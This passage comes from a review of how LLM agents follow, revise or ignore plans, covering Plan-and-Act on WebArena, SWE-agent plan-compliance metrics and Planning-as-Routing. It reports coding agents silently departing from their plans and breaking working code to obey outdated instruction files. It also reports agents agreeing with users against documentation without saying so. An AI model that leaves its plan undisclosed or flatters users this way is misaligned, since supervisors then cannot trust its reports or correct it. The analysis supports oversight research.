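| Trained, fixed plan | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |
| The same, with written reasoning before each plan and action | – | 57.58% |

Adding a Planner did not in itself improve performance. An untrained Planner lowered the trained Executor's success rate by 13 percentage points, which Erdogan and colleagues attribute to poor plans confusing the Executor. Even the best result with a fixed plan was below the previous record of 49.1%, held by WebRL, a single model trained by reinforcement learning.

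Re-planning then raised the result from 43.63% to 53.94%, or 17 more tasks out of 165. The untrained Executor gained more, almost 15 points. But the re-planning Planner was also trained differently, with extra examples and with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Plan-and-Act also didn't test less frequent re-planning, such as a new plan every five actions. The gain is probably real, since it appears with every Executor tested, but we can't tell from these comparisons how much of it comes from re-planning so often.

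Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) knew of no established web agent that strictly followed a plan made in advance, so they built one for *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*. They used WebArena, the larger benchmark from which WebArena-Lite is drawn, to compare it with an agent that chose each action as it went. The step-by-step agent succeeded in 38.41% of tasks and kept closer to the routes people had taken. The full-plan agent did better on technical measures, such as how accurately it picked page elements (89%).

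Plan-and-Act's scores are no longer near the top. On full WebArena it reached 45.7% with Llama and 48.15% with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, while *WebNavigator* (2026) reached 63.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks*, a collection of published results, lists cotomi Act at 75.7% in May 2026. Plan-and-Act did better on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, scoring 81.36% against 87% for OpenAI's computer-using agent in Wizwand's *Web Navigation on WebVoyager (test)*. Researchers have also moved on to harder tests such as *WebArena-Pro* (2026), where the best two agents, running GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both completed 62.3% of tasks.

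GPT-5.5, a newer model, scored below Plan-and-Act's 57.58% on the same 165 tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran it with a limit of 25 actions, and its best setting scored 30.91%. The score rose to 38.18% after people reviewed the failures and found that the automatic evaluator had rejected some correct work. GPT-5.5 had no special training on these sites, so Plan-and-Act's higher score probably owes a good deal to its training data. Some stronger systems still use a separate planner. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of web agents, OpAgent reached 71.6% on WebArena with Gemini 3 Pro as planner and a separately trained model to locate items on the page.

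### How often a plan should change

Web tasks show why frequent re-planning is useful. If the task is to follow a software project's top contributor, the Planner can't name that person until the Executor opens the list of contributors. A search may also return nothing, or a button may not be where the Planner expected it. With a fixed plan, the Executor has to handle all of this alone, and its decisions never change the plan. Re-planning returns these decisions to the Planner, which is supposed to make them.

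That is an argument for re-planning when a page reveals something important, which need not be after every click. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. Let $V(c_t, p)$ be the reward an agent can expect from context $c_t$ if it follows plan $p$. The benefit of replacing the old plan $p_{t-1}$ with a new one is

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = E\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right],$$

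and the agent should re-plan only when this exceeds

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first two drawbacks are the price of the text and the delay. The third is changing course too often, such as switching back and forth between two subgoals, which does more harm when the plans are poor.

Paglieri and colleagues tested untrained models in Crafter, a survival game, and in a search through a partly hidden network. The models did best when they planned every few steps. In the network search, they backtracked most when they planned at every step. In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, the agent did best on BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following tasks, when it updated the plan at every step. Updating only every fifth step cut success by 14.96%. But that agent had been trained to re-plan at every step, which may explain the difference. Erdogan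 and colleagues call re-planning after every action inefficient in their own Plan-and-Act system, and suggest letting the Executor decide when it needs a new plan.

The formula leaves out the time a person spends reading each new plan. For a supervised agent, that may well be the largest term, and including it makes selective re-planning look more attractive. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner in a game re-planned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. It made two new plans per episode, few enough for a person to review, while other rules for when to re-plan produced 43 to 169 and earned similar rewards. It is an open question whether web pages provide equally clear signals that a plan has gone wrong.

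### What an approval of the first plan covers

Plan-and-Act took about 11 actions per task on average, so it revised its first plan roughly ten times. The first plan formally governs only one action before another plan replaces it, but approval of that plan can remain valid for longer, because a revision may repeat the remaining steps or just add detail. In the order-count example, the first plan still described what the system was doing when the run ended, whereas in the library example it no longer did after one failed search.

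Even occasional changes add up over ten revisions. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of altering something the approver cares about, independently of the others. Then all ten revisions leave those parts of the plan unchanged in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of runs. With two revisions the figure is 81%, though less frequent revisions may each change more. The 10% is invented, and no study of Plan-and-Act has measured the real rate. Some evidence suggests that revised plans differ more from what people would write. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), re-planning reduced the share of plans in ordinary language that perfectly matched a human plan from 60.6% to 56.1%, even though agents completed more of the subgoals in the revised plans.

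Replanning leaves the Planner and Executor as separate components. The Planner still writes plans and the Executor still issues actions, each with its own instructions, and a developer can replace either one. But each revision makes deciding and acting less separate in time, because the plan for the remaining steps can change until the last action. With a new plan after every action, the run alternates between deciding and acting much as a ReAct loop does. Paglieri and colleagues describe both ReAct and Plan-and-Act as always planning. Plan-and-Act does record all the remaining steps before each action, which ReAct doesn't require.

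### Order, authority, disclosure and checkpoint

| Test | LangChain's agent (2023) | Plan-and-Act with re-planning |
|---|---|---|
| Order: is the decision complete before the action? | The list of steps is, but the choice of tools and inputs is not | Only for the next action, and not always then, since the Executor picks the details |
| Authority: can the executor go beyond the plan? | Yes, within a step, using any tool it has | Yes, and it can also skip steps or end the run |
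| Disclosure: does a change of course produce a revised plan? | No | Yes, if the Planner makes the change; the Executor's own departures may go unrecorded |
| Checkpoint: does the run wait for a person? | No | No |

LangChain's agent does better on authority in one respect, because its code fixes the order in which the executor receives the steps. Plan-and-Act is much stronger on disclosure. It instructs its Planner to check the current page to see whether earlier actions succeeded, so the Planner may detect a departure from the plan and record it in the next one, but only after the action has happened.

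In the Planner's re-planning instructions, the "user who is navigating" a website is the Executor. If a developer added a real person and asked them to approve every plan, they would be interrupted about 11 times per task, many of them over a scroll or a date field. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about approval fatigue applies here. A single approval at the start would come before the system had seen any prices. It would be better to ask just before an order or a message goes out and show the current plan beside the exact action, so that the person could also check whether the Executor was about to follow the plan.

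## How far SWE-agent follows an instructed plan

Plan-and-Act's Executor can skip a step or end the run early, but the system's success rates don't show how often this happens. *From Plan to Action* offers better evidence from SWE-agent, a programming agent. It compares the plan in SWE-agent's instructions with what the agent did in thousands of attempts to fix real bugs.

SWE-agent lets a language model search through code, edit files and run commands. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every run, contains a plan with four phases:

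- Navigation (N): find and read the files that matter for the bug.
- Reproduction (R): write and run a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): edit the code to fix it.
- Validation (V): run the reproduction tests again, and write new ones to check the fix.

The study uses no separate planner. A single model reads the same plan for every bug and does all the work. The study therefore tests whether a model follows a written plan, and can't show whether a design with two components keeps deciding separate from acting. It is still relevant to such designs because a language-model executor also receives its plan as text. A specially trained executor, like Plan-and-Act's, might follow its plan more closely than these models did.

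The plan also specifies only the kinds of work and their order, not which file to change or how. The model decides those details as it works, so even if it followed the plan perfectly, a supervisor would have no finished decision to approve before the first edit.

### Four models and eight plans

The study ran SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral's coding model Devstral-small. Under eight versions of the plan, each model attempted the 500 issues (bug reports and similar requests) in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from Python projects on GitHub, and 31 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

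| Version | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V |
| No plan | Only the request to fix the issue |
| No reproduction | N, P, V |
| No validation | N, R, P |
| Regression tests added | The project's existing tests, then N, R, P, V, then the existing tests again |
| Summary added | N, R, P, V, then a summary of the changes |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V |
| Reminder | N, R, P, V, with the plan repeated every five steps |

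The paper's conference version, accepted in June 2026, covers 21,120 trajectories. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, which covers 16,991.

The agents' results differed significantly across three runs of the same standard plan. DeepSeek-R1 had the same outcome all three times on only 287 of the 500 issues, and GPT-5 mini, the most consistent model, on 401. A difference of a few issues between two plans therefore means little.

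### Scoring a run against the plan

Software labels each action in a trajectory with a letter for its phase, so each run becomes a string of letters. In one successful run, DeepSeek-R1 opened the buggy file (N), wrote and ran a test (R), edited the file (P), tested the edit (V), edited again to handle some unusual cases (P) and tested once more (V). With consecutive repeats removed, the string for that run is N R P V P V.

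Three measures compare such a string with the plan. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Plan phase compliance is a measure of plan adherence, meaning how much of the plan the agent carries out:

$$\text{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}.$$

Plan order compliance is a measure of order fidelity, meaning whether the agent carries out the steps in the planned order. Let $i_k$ be the position in the run where the plan's $k$-th phase first occurs. Then

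$$\text{POC} = \frac{\text{LIS}(i_1, \dots, i_m)}{m},$$

where LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, that is, the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order. Plan phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan does not include:

$$\text{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, $\text{PC} = (\text{PPC} \cdot \text{POC} \cdot \text{PPF})^{1/3}$. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a high score on one measure can't fully make up for a low one on another.

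In one published example, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 on reproduction and steps 5 to 7 looking through the code. It first tried to patch at step 8 and first validated at step 10. Listed in plan order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so the order score is 3/4. All four phases occur and nothing else does, so the other two scores are 1, and the overall score is $0.75^{1/3} \approx 0.91$.

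Neither example run fixed its bug. In the second, the agent read files in steps 1 to 3, edited the code in step 4 and submitted. Two of the four phases are missing, so phase compliance is 1/2. Order compliance is also 1/2, because missing phases count as out of order. Phase fidelity is 1, and the overall score is $0.25^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

The overall score does little to distinguish kinds of departure from the plan. An agent that completes all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests gets 4/5 for phase fidelity and 0.93 overall, close to the 0.91 of the agent that started with the wrong phase. A run of N R P V P gets a perfect 1 even though the agent submitted its last edit untested, because the order measure uses only the first occurrence of each phase. An agent that goes through the phases in order but edits the wrong file also gets 1.

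### What the models did with the standard plan

The table shows average scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each cell lists the score for issues the agent resolved, then the score for those it did not.

| Model | Issues resolved | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
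| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

Devstral-small went through nearly every phase in order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction and went straight from reading the code to editing it. The phases it did carry out must almost always have come in the planned order, because its order score equals its phase score, which is the highest the order score can be. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but skipped some phases. Both DeepSeek models often wrote a test before looking through the code.

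Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost points on phase fidelity mainly because they ran regression tests, which the plan doesn't mention. These are a project's existing tests for checking that a change breaks nothing. *From Plan to Action* counts running them as a departure from the plan but considers it useful, and concludes that the plan is incomplete.

The overall score was higher on resolved issues for three of the four models, but only the differences for Devstral-small (0.02) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04) were statistically significant, and both were small. It also isn't clear that following the plan caused the success. An agent that gets stuck may run out of steps before it reaches validation, in which case the failure lowers the score.

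### Habits that survive a change of plan

With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small still mostly followed the standard sequence of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. GPT-5 mini also followed much of it but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. All four models resolved fewer issues than with the standard plan. The drop was minor for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had not followed the plan especially well when given one.

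Devstral-small's near-perfect scores are weak evidence that it was following the plan, since it would mostly have done the same work without one. A better test is to ask for something the model doesn't usually do.

The reordered plan put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small's order score on resolved issues fell from 0.99 to 0.75. A run that swaps those two phases relative to the plan scores exactly 0.75, so Devstral-small must have kept reproducing first in almost every one of those runs. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, as instructed, but it had tended to do that without a plan too. It resolved 196 issues instead of 191, which is well within the variation between runs.

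Leaving a phase out of the plan did not always stop the agent from carrying it out. When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often still reproduced the bug, though less consistently than with no plan, and their success rates fell. When the plan omitted validation, GPT-5 mini's performance dropped the most, apparently because it relies on that phase to catch bad patches before submitting them.

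Adding steps to the plan worked when the steps suited the model. Told to run the existing tests at the start, GPT-5 mini did so, while Devstral-small waited until after navigation. Both resolved about as many issues as before, but DeepSeek-V3 resolved fewer and left out more of the plan. Asking for a closing summary changed little for three of the models, because the summary came after the work of resolving the issue.

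DeepSeek-R1's results under the altered plans need separate treatment because many of its runs broke down. The model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the plan omitted reproduction and in 413 when the plan added a summary. It put these calls in its answer as plain text, where SWE-agent could not execute them, and the run ended after repeated errors. Its low compliance scores in these settings therefore mostly reflect runs that stopped early, and are weak evidence about whether it would otherwise have followed the plan. The study concludes that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, but DeepSeek-R1's very large drops make the evidence for this look stronger than it would from the other three models alone.

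More capable models also have habits that instructions can change to varying degrees. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent, on the same 500 issues. They told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of runs that switched.

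| Model | Instruction | Runs with a new test file, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write one | 2% → 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write one | 62% → 98% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 98% → 30% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88% → 15% |

The models told to start writing tests nearly always did, while those told to stop still wrote them in a fair number of runs. Different models received the two instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether stopping a habit is generally harder than starting one. But the results do show that a single explicit instruction can greatly change a strong model's behavior. The reordered plan in *From Plan to Action* was subtler, since it rearranged the phases without forbidding anything.

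### Causes the study suggests

All of this concerns what the agents did. The study also offers reasons for it, which it describes as speculation.

Habits learned in training are the best-supported explanation. A model that learned a workflow from examples of bug fixing would tend to repeat it when given no plan and keep to it when the plan changes, and Devstral-small did both. However, the researchers inferred these habits from behavior and didn't examine the training data or retrain a model to see whether its workflow changed.

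They also suggest that a plan loses influence as a run gets longer, because file contents and error messages accumulate alongside it. To test this, they repeated the plan every five steps. All four models resolved more issues, even when counting only the issues whose outcome had been stable across the repeated runs. But compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, so better compliance can't be the main reason for the higher success rates. The researchers credit the reminders with keeping agents from wandering into unrelated directories, which the three measures would not detect.

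Other results in the study are also evidence against length as the main cause. Devstral-small complied best, yet its runs averaged 86 distinct actions, against 15 for DeepSeek-V3 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1. Across all runs, compliance rose very slightly with trajectory size. A longer run gives an agent more chances to get through every phase, so these results don't rule out an effect of length. That effect may be too small to detect given the differences between models.

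Another suggested explanation is contamination. If the models saw the benchmark's issues or their solutions in training, they may remember the fix and have no need to reproduce the bug. SWE-bench Pro should be less affected, because its designers chose code whose licenses make it less likely to end up in training data, but average compliance was 13% lower there. The agents gave up early on reproduction tests and checked patches with existing tests instead, or kept alternating between navigation and patching without reaching validation.

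That result fits contamination, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the issues are harder and the agents got stuck. The sample is also small. The researchers kept only the 31 of 266 Python issues that at least one of the four models had resolved with the standard plan, because success rates would otherwise have been close to zero.

For DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls, they suggest training that favors short-term rewards. None of the experiments tests this.

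### When leaving the plan helps

Departing from the plan is often reasonable, although the discussion so far has counted it as a fault. A developer who reads a bug report that names the faulty line might reasonably fix it without first writing a failing test. *From Plan to Action* describes similar behavior in GPT-5 mini, which skips reproducing the bug on easier issues and follows the plan more closely on hard ones.

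The scores only partly support the idea that GPT-5 mini adapts how much of the plan it follows to an issue's difficulty. Among the issues it resolved, it covered 72% of the phases on easy ones and 85% on hard ones. Among those it failed to resolve, it covered 82% on easy ones and 62% on hard ones. The figures for resolved issues fit a model that adapts well to difficulty, but those for unresolved issues look more like a model that sometimes skips phases it needs.

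The bugs that agents fixed only without the plan are better evidence that a plan can hinder an agent. There were 96 such cases across the four models, but only 31 remain after excluding issues whose outcome varied between repeated runs, and 16 of those are for Devstral-small. In the trajectories, the researchers consistently found that a model given the standard plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch, without success, to satisfy that test, while the same model without the plan skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

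Chen and colleagues' results also weaken the case for requiring a particular step. GPT-5.2 resolved 359 of 500 issues (71.8%) while writing new test files in 2.4% of its runs. When it was required to write them, it again resolved 359, although 27 issues went from unresolved to resolved and another 27 from resolved to unresolved. It may have checked its work in ways these figures do not count, such as running existing tests or short commands.

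An agent can break working code by following its instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents a file of project instructions that no longer matched the code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

So a supervisor should not want an agent that follows its plan whatever happens, but this doesn't excuse the agent from reporting its departures. In the example that scored 0.63, the agent went from navigation to a patch and failed. In the runs without a plan, agents skipped reproduction and succeeded. A supervisor who sees only the finished patch can't tell these cases apart, and presumably the agent can't either when it chooses to skip a step.

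A skipped test also affects how much a developer should trust the patch. A developer who believes that a test failed before the change and passed after it has good reason to accept the patch after a quick look. Without such a test, she may want to write one, even if the patch is correct, because she doesn't yet know that it is. But if she judges the work by its plan, she has no reason to check whether the test was skipped.

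Possible contamination makes this more pressing. The study calls the fixes that appeared only without the plan "alarming but interesting", because the model may have remembered the solutions. A remembered fix is fine for that bug, but a supervisor can't use it to judge how the agent would handle a new bug in private code. The missing reproduction phase would be one of the few visible signs that the fix was remembered.

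Approval fatigue limits how much an agent should report, and an extra run of the existing tests is hardly worth an interruption. If the agent skips a planned check, that probably deserves a line in its report, and agents can provide one. In the stale-instructions study, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, and Codex CLI and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then mostly followed the existing code. With that sentence added, no Codex run rewrote working code. The agents had good reasons to depart from their instructions, and in all 160 runs they told the user about the conflicts they found.

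### Newer models

GPT-5 mini and the other three models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and no comparable measurement of plan compliance appears to exist for the strongest models. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured order fidelity on SWE-bench Verified, but the models it tested, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, aren't among the strongest either.

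The closest evidence on current coding products is about other kinds of instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked whether agents' code changes followed the instructions in their projects' context files, which hold standing rules for an agent. On average, an instruction was followed in 66.0% of the relevant changes by GitHub Copilot, 52.2% of those by Claude Code and 51.2% of those by OpenAI Codex. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so each could score only 0% or 100%. These percentages are not comparable with the compliance scores above, partly because a rule such as a naming convention is quite different from a sequence of phases.

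In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) found large differences in what recent agents disclose. Users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, and Parikh recorded whether the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this in six replies each, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in only three of six replies when it ran in Google's Gemini CLI, so the surrounding software matters as well as the model. Six replies per agent is a very small sample, but results this far apart make it unwise to assume that a more capable agent will report its departures from the plan.

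### Authority and disclosure in SWE-agent

SWE-agent fails the authority test because the plan is text in the prompt and no code checks it. The model can edit a file at the first step, skip validation or submit at any time. The experiments show that models do depart from the plan, and that a model's training can affect its behavior more than the plan does. Oota and colleagues instead enforce the plan in control flow.

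SWE-agent also fails the disclosure test. When GPT-5 mini skips reproduction, SWE-agent issues no revised plan, and the prompt still lists all four phases at the end of the run. Every departure in the study is therefore a silent re-planning. The trajectory records each action, so a supervisor could work out what happened, but with Devstral-small that means reading dozens of different actions to find out whether one kind of test came before or after an edit.

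The researchers' labelling software could do some of this reading, because it assigns phases automatically. They used it only on finished runs, but a version that worked during the run could notice when the model edited code before writing a reproduction test. SWE-agent could then pause, or ask the model either to write the test or to issue a revised plan without it. Like the existing labels, the live version would show only whether a test had been written, not whether it was any use, so it would have missed the faulty reproduction tests that misled agents.

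## A plan as advice and as control flow in Planning-as-Routing

SWE-agent's plan is a passage in the prompt, so it is advice that the model can ignore. Software can instead make the plan part of the control flow by holding it, giving the model one step at a time and determining when the next step begins. Oota and colleagues call this second arrangement Planning-as-Routing, and they tested both with the same models, tools and tasks.

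Plan-and-Act and LangChain's 2023 agent differ in the same way, since Plan-and-Act's Executor keeps track of its own place in the plan, while LangChain's agent does this in code. *TROVE* (2026) presents an agent that edits the unfinished part of its route, and it describes a similar range of designs. A ReAct loop commits only to its next action, some agents keep a plan and repair it when results contradict it, and others can move only along the paths of a state machine or workflow.

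### Three conditions and four kinds of plan

In the first condition, a ReAct loop works on the task with no plan. In the second, the model chooses a kind of plan, writes one and passes it to the same ReAct loop as text. In the third, the model names a kind of plan, and a fixed rule in code (the router) sends the task to an executor specific to that kind. There are four of these executors:

- **Predefined.** A planner writes a complete list of up to eight steps. The executor receives them one by one, and the list stays the same even if a step fails.
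- **Sequential.** A planner writes two to five steps. After each step, a replanner continues, revises the rest of the plan or stops.
- **Hierarchical.** An orchestrator splits the task into two to four subgoals. Further orchestrators split these again, to a depth of at most three levels, and workers at the bottom carry out the individual actions.
- **Search.** A planner writes up to four competing plans. An executor tries each one from a freshly reset environment, and a language-model judge then picks the best attempt, using a checklist that another model call wrote from the task description alone.

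The predefined executor follows a fixed list, as ReWOO does, but a language model carries out each step. The sequential executor re-plans much as Plan-and-Act does, except that code tracks the current step.

The tasks came from four benchmarks: 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web, 204 in WebArena, and the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Oota and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, generally three times per setting, with a limit of 24 environment steps. On SWE-bench the agents could edit code but could not run tests.

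### How often the ReAct executor kept the order

To measure order fidelity in the second condition, a rule-based checker removes from the plan any text that does not call for an action. It then tries to match each remaining step to an action in the trajectory. A run passes only if all the remaining steps have matches and the matches come in the planned order.

In one published run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent did all this with one extra move, to a second countertop, and extra actions don't count against a run. In another run, the agent had two plans for heating a tomato and throwing it away, one for each place the tomato might be. It looked in both places, then spent 14 of its 20 recorded actions on the microwave and never got to the garbage can.

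The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Shortest plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
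| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

Some of these figures conflict with others in the paper. Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but one of the table's results for them, Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench, is below that range. Several of their other SWE-bench tables omit Gemma, so that result may be a late addition.

The conflict over the length of WebArena plans matters more. In their discussion, Oota and colleagues report 65.6–69.1% fidelity on WebArena and treat it as a special case because its plans are short, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. In their table, WebArena plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as plans on the other benchmarks. If the table is right, short plans don't explain the high fidelity. Among plans of the same length, WebArena runs also passed more often than runs on other benchmarks.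 The ReAct executor may have followed WebArena plans better, or the checker may be more lenient there, since its matching rules differ by benchmark.

### What an all-or-nothing score does to long plans

Oota and colleagues conclude that the ReAct executor departs from its plan more as plans get longer. That is true of whole plans, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses its hold on the plan as the run goes on. Suppose an executor keeps each step with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. A plan of $n$ steps then passes with probability

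$$F(n) = q^n.$$

With $q = 0.8$, 33% of five-step plans pass but only 11% of ten-step plans do, even though the executor is equally reliable on every step. The phase compliance score that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) used for SWE-agent doesn't fall with plan length in this way, because it gives partial credit. A run that skips one of four phases scores 0.75 on their measure and zero on this one.

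The formula also gives a rough test for growing drift. If the drop in the table came only from multiplying a constant rate, $F(n)^{1/n}$ would be about the same at every length. The next table shows this value for Qwen3.6, the only model with a non-zero result for plans of 8–10 steps on all four benchmarks. Here $n$ is the midpoint of each range (4.5, 6.5 and 9 steps).

| Benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
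|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mind2Web | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| WebArena | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, a constant rate per step accounts for nearly all of the decline. WebArena drops slightly more than a constant rate would produce, and ALFWorld drops much more. However, the test can miss a modest drift. If some runs are more reliable than others, the reliable ones make up more of the passes among long plans, which raises the implied rate.

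In ALFWorld, long plans tended to be hierarchical, so the effects of length and plan type are hard to separate. Gemma kept the order in 49.4% of its sequential plans, which averaged 4.3 steps. At the same rate per step, it should have kept the order in about 19% of ten-step plans, but it did so in only 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged ten steps. The executor may handle nested plans badly, or it may have run out of actions, which can easily happen if it spends 14 of them on a microwave.

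The all-or-nothing score is still informative for a supervisor who has approved a whole plan. If she wants all ten steps of a plan carried out in order, these models will rarely do that in a ReAct loop, whatever the cause. But the score is a poor guide to how far a typical run departs from its plan, because a run that misses one step out of ten fails just like a run that misses all ten.

The checker also allows extra actions, so the measure does not test authority. An agent that bought the water filters as planned and then placed a second order with the other supplier would pass.

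### Agreement with human annotators

Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Oota and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people reached 0.35, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 of the 100 runs. The checker reached 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other.

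The checker disagrees with people about as much as they disagree with each other, and Oota and colleagues conclude from this that it has no systematic bias. Kappa doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show whether the checker passes more or fewer runs than people would. The low agreement between the two people suggests that the question is vague. If the plan was to look for a pillow first and the agent went straight to the right chair, two reasonable readers could differ on whether it kept to the plan. The comparison also covers only ALFWorld, and the other benchmarks have different rules.

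Matching errors compound over a plan's steps, just as skipped steps do. If the checker missed 5% of the steps an agent had carried out, it would reject 40% of perfectly executed ten-step plans. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The broader finding, that a ReAct executor often doesn't carry out the listed steps in order, is more reliable, because only a very bad checker would turn mostly faithful runs into pass rates of 12–45%.

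### Handing out a step and carrying it out

Oota and colleagues did not run the checker on Planning-as-Routing. They count those runs as faithful by construction, because the software's record shows that it handed out the steps in the planned order. That claim is correct about the hand-offs, but it doesn't cover what the model did with each step.

The predefined executor's prompt describes the current step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tells the model to ignore it if the task needs something different. The workers in the hierarchical executor and the executors that try out candidate plans in search receive the same instruction. Only the sequential executor's prompt leaves it out. A log from the predefined executor could therefore list all six steps of the mug plan in order even if the model had ignored half of them.

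Oota and colleagues separately measured plan adherence, the share of a plan's steps that an executor completed within the limit. On ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed 86–93% of the steps and the whole plan in 54–73% of tasks. On SWE-bench with DeepSeek, it completed 30% of the steps and the whole plan in only 1% of tasks. The hierarchical executor completed 16% of the steps there and the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks.

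By comparison, DeepSeek in a ReAct loop passed the checker on 25.4% of SWE-bench runs. The two figures come from different measures and different plans, so they don't show that the ReAct loop was more faithful. But the checker would presumably fail nearly all of the predefined executor's SWE-bench runs if it treated them as it treats ReAct runs, because a run that left most steps undone can't have carried out every step in order.

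Some of those steps were impossible. One published hierarchical plan for a SWE-bench issue calls for running a test to confirm the bug and later running the full test suite, but the environment blocks both. The hierarchical executor still fixed the issue in both attempts. An executor that had to complete every step would have got stuck, which is a fair argument for letting it treat steps as hints. This also means that the code enforces the order in which steps are assigned, while the model decides whether to carry them out.

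### Where the higher success rates came from

Oota and colleagues attribute their largest gains to how an agent executes its plan. Their main example is DeepSeek on ALFWorld, where success rises from 48% with a plan in a ReAct loop to 92% with the search executor applied to every task. The table shows DeepSeek's success rates with all the executors.

| Benchmark | ReAct, no plan | ReAct with plan | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search | Router's choice |
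|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 72.1% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 46.0% |

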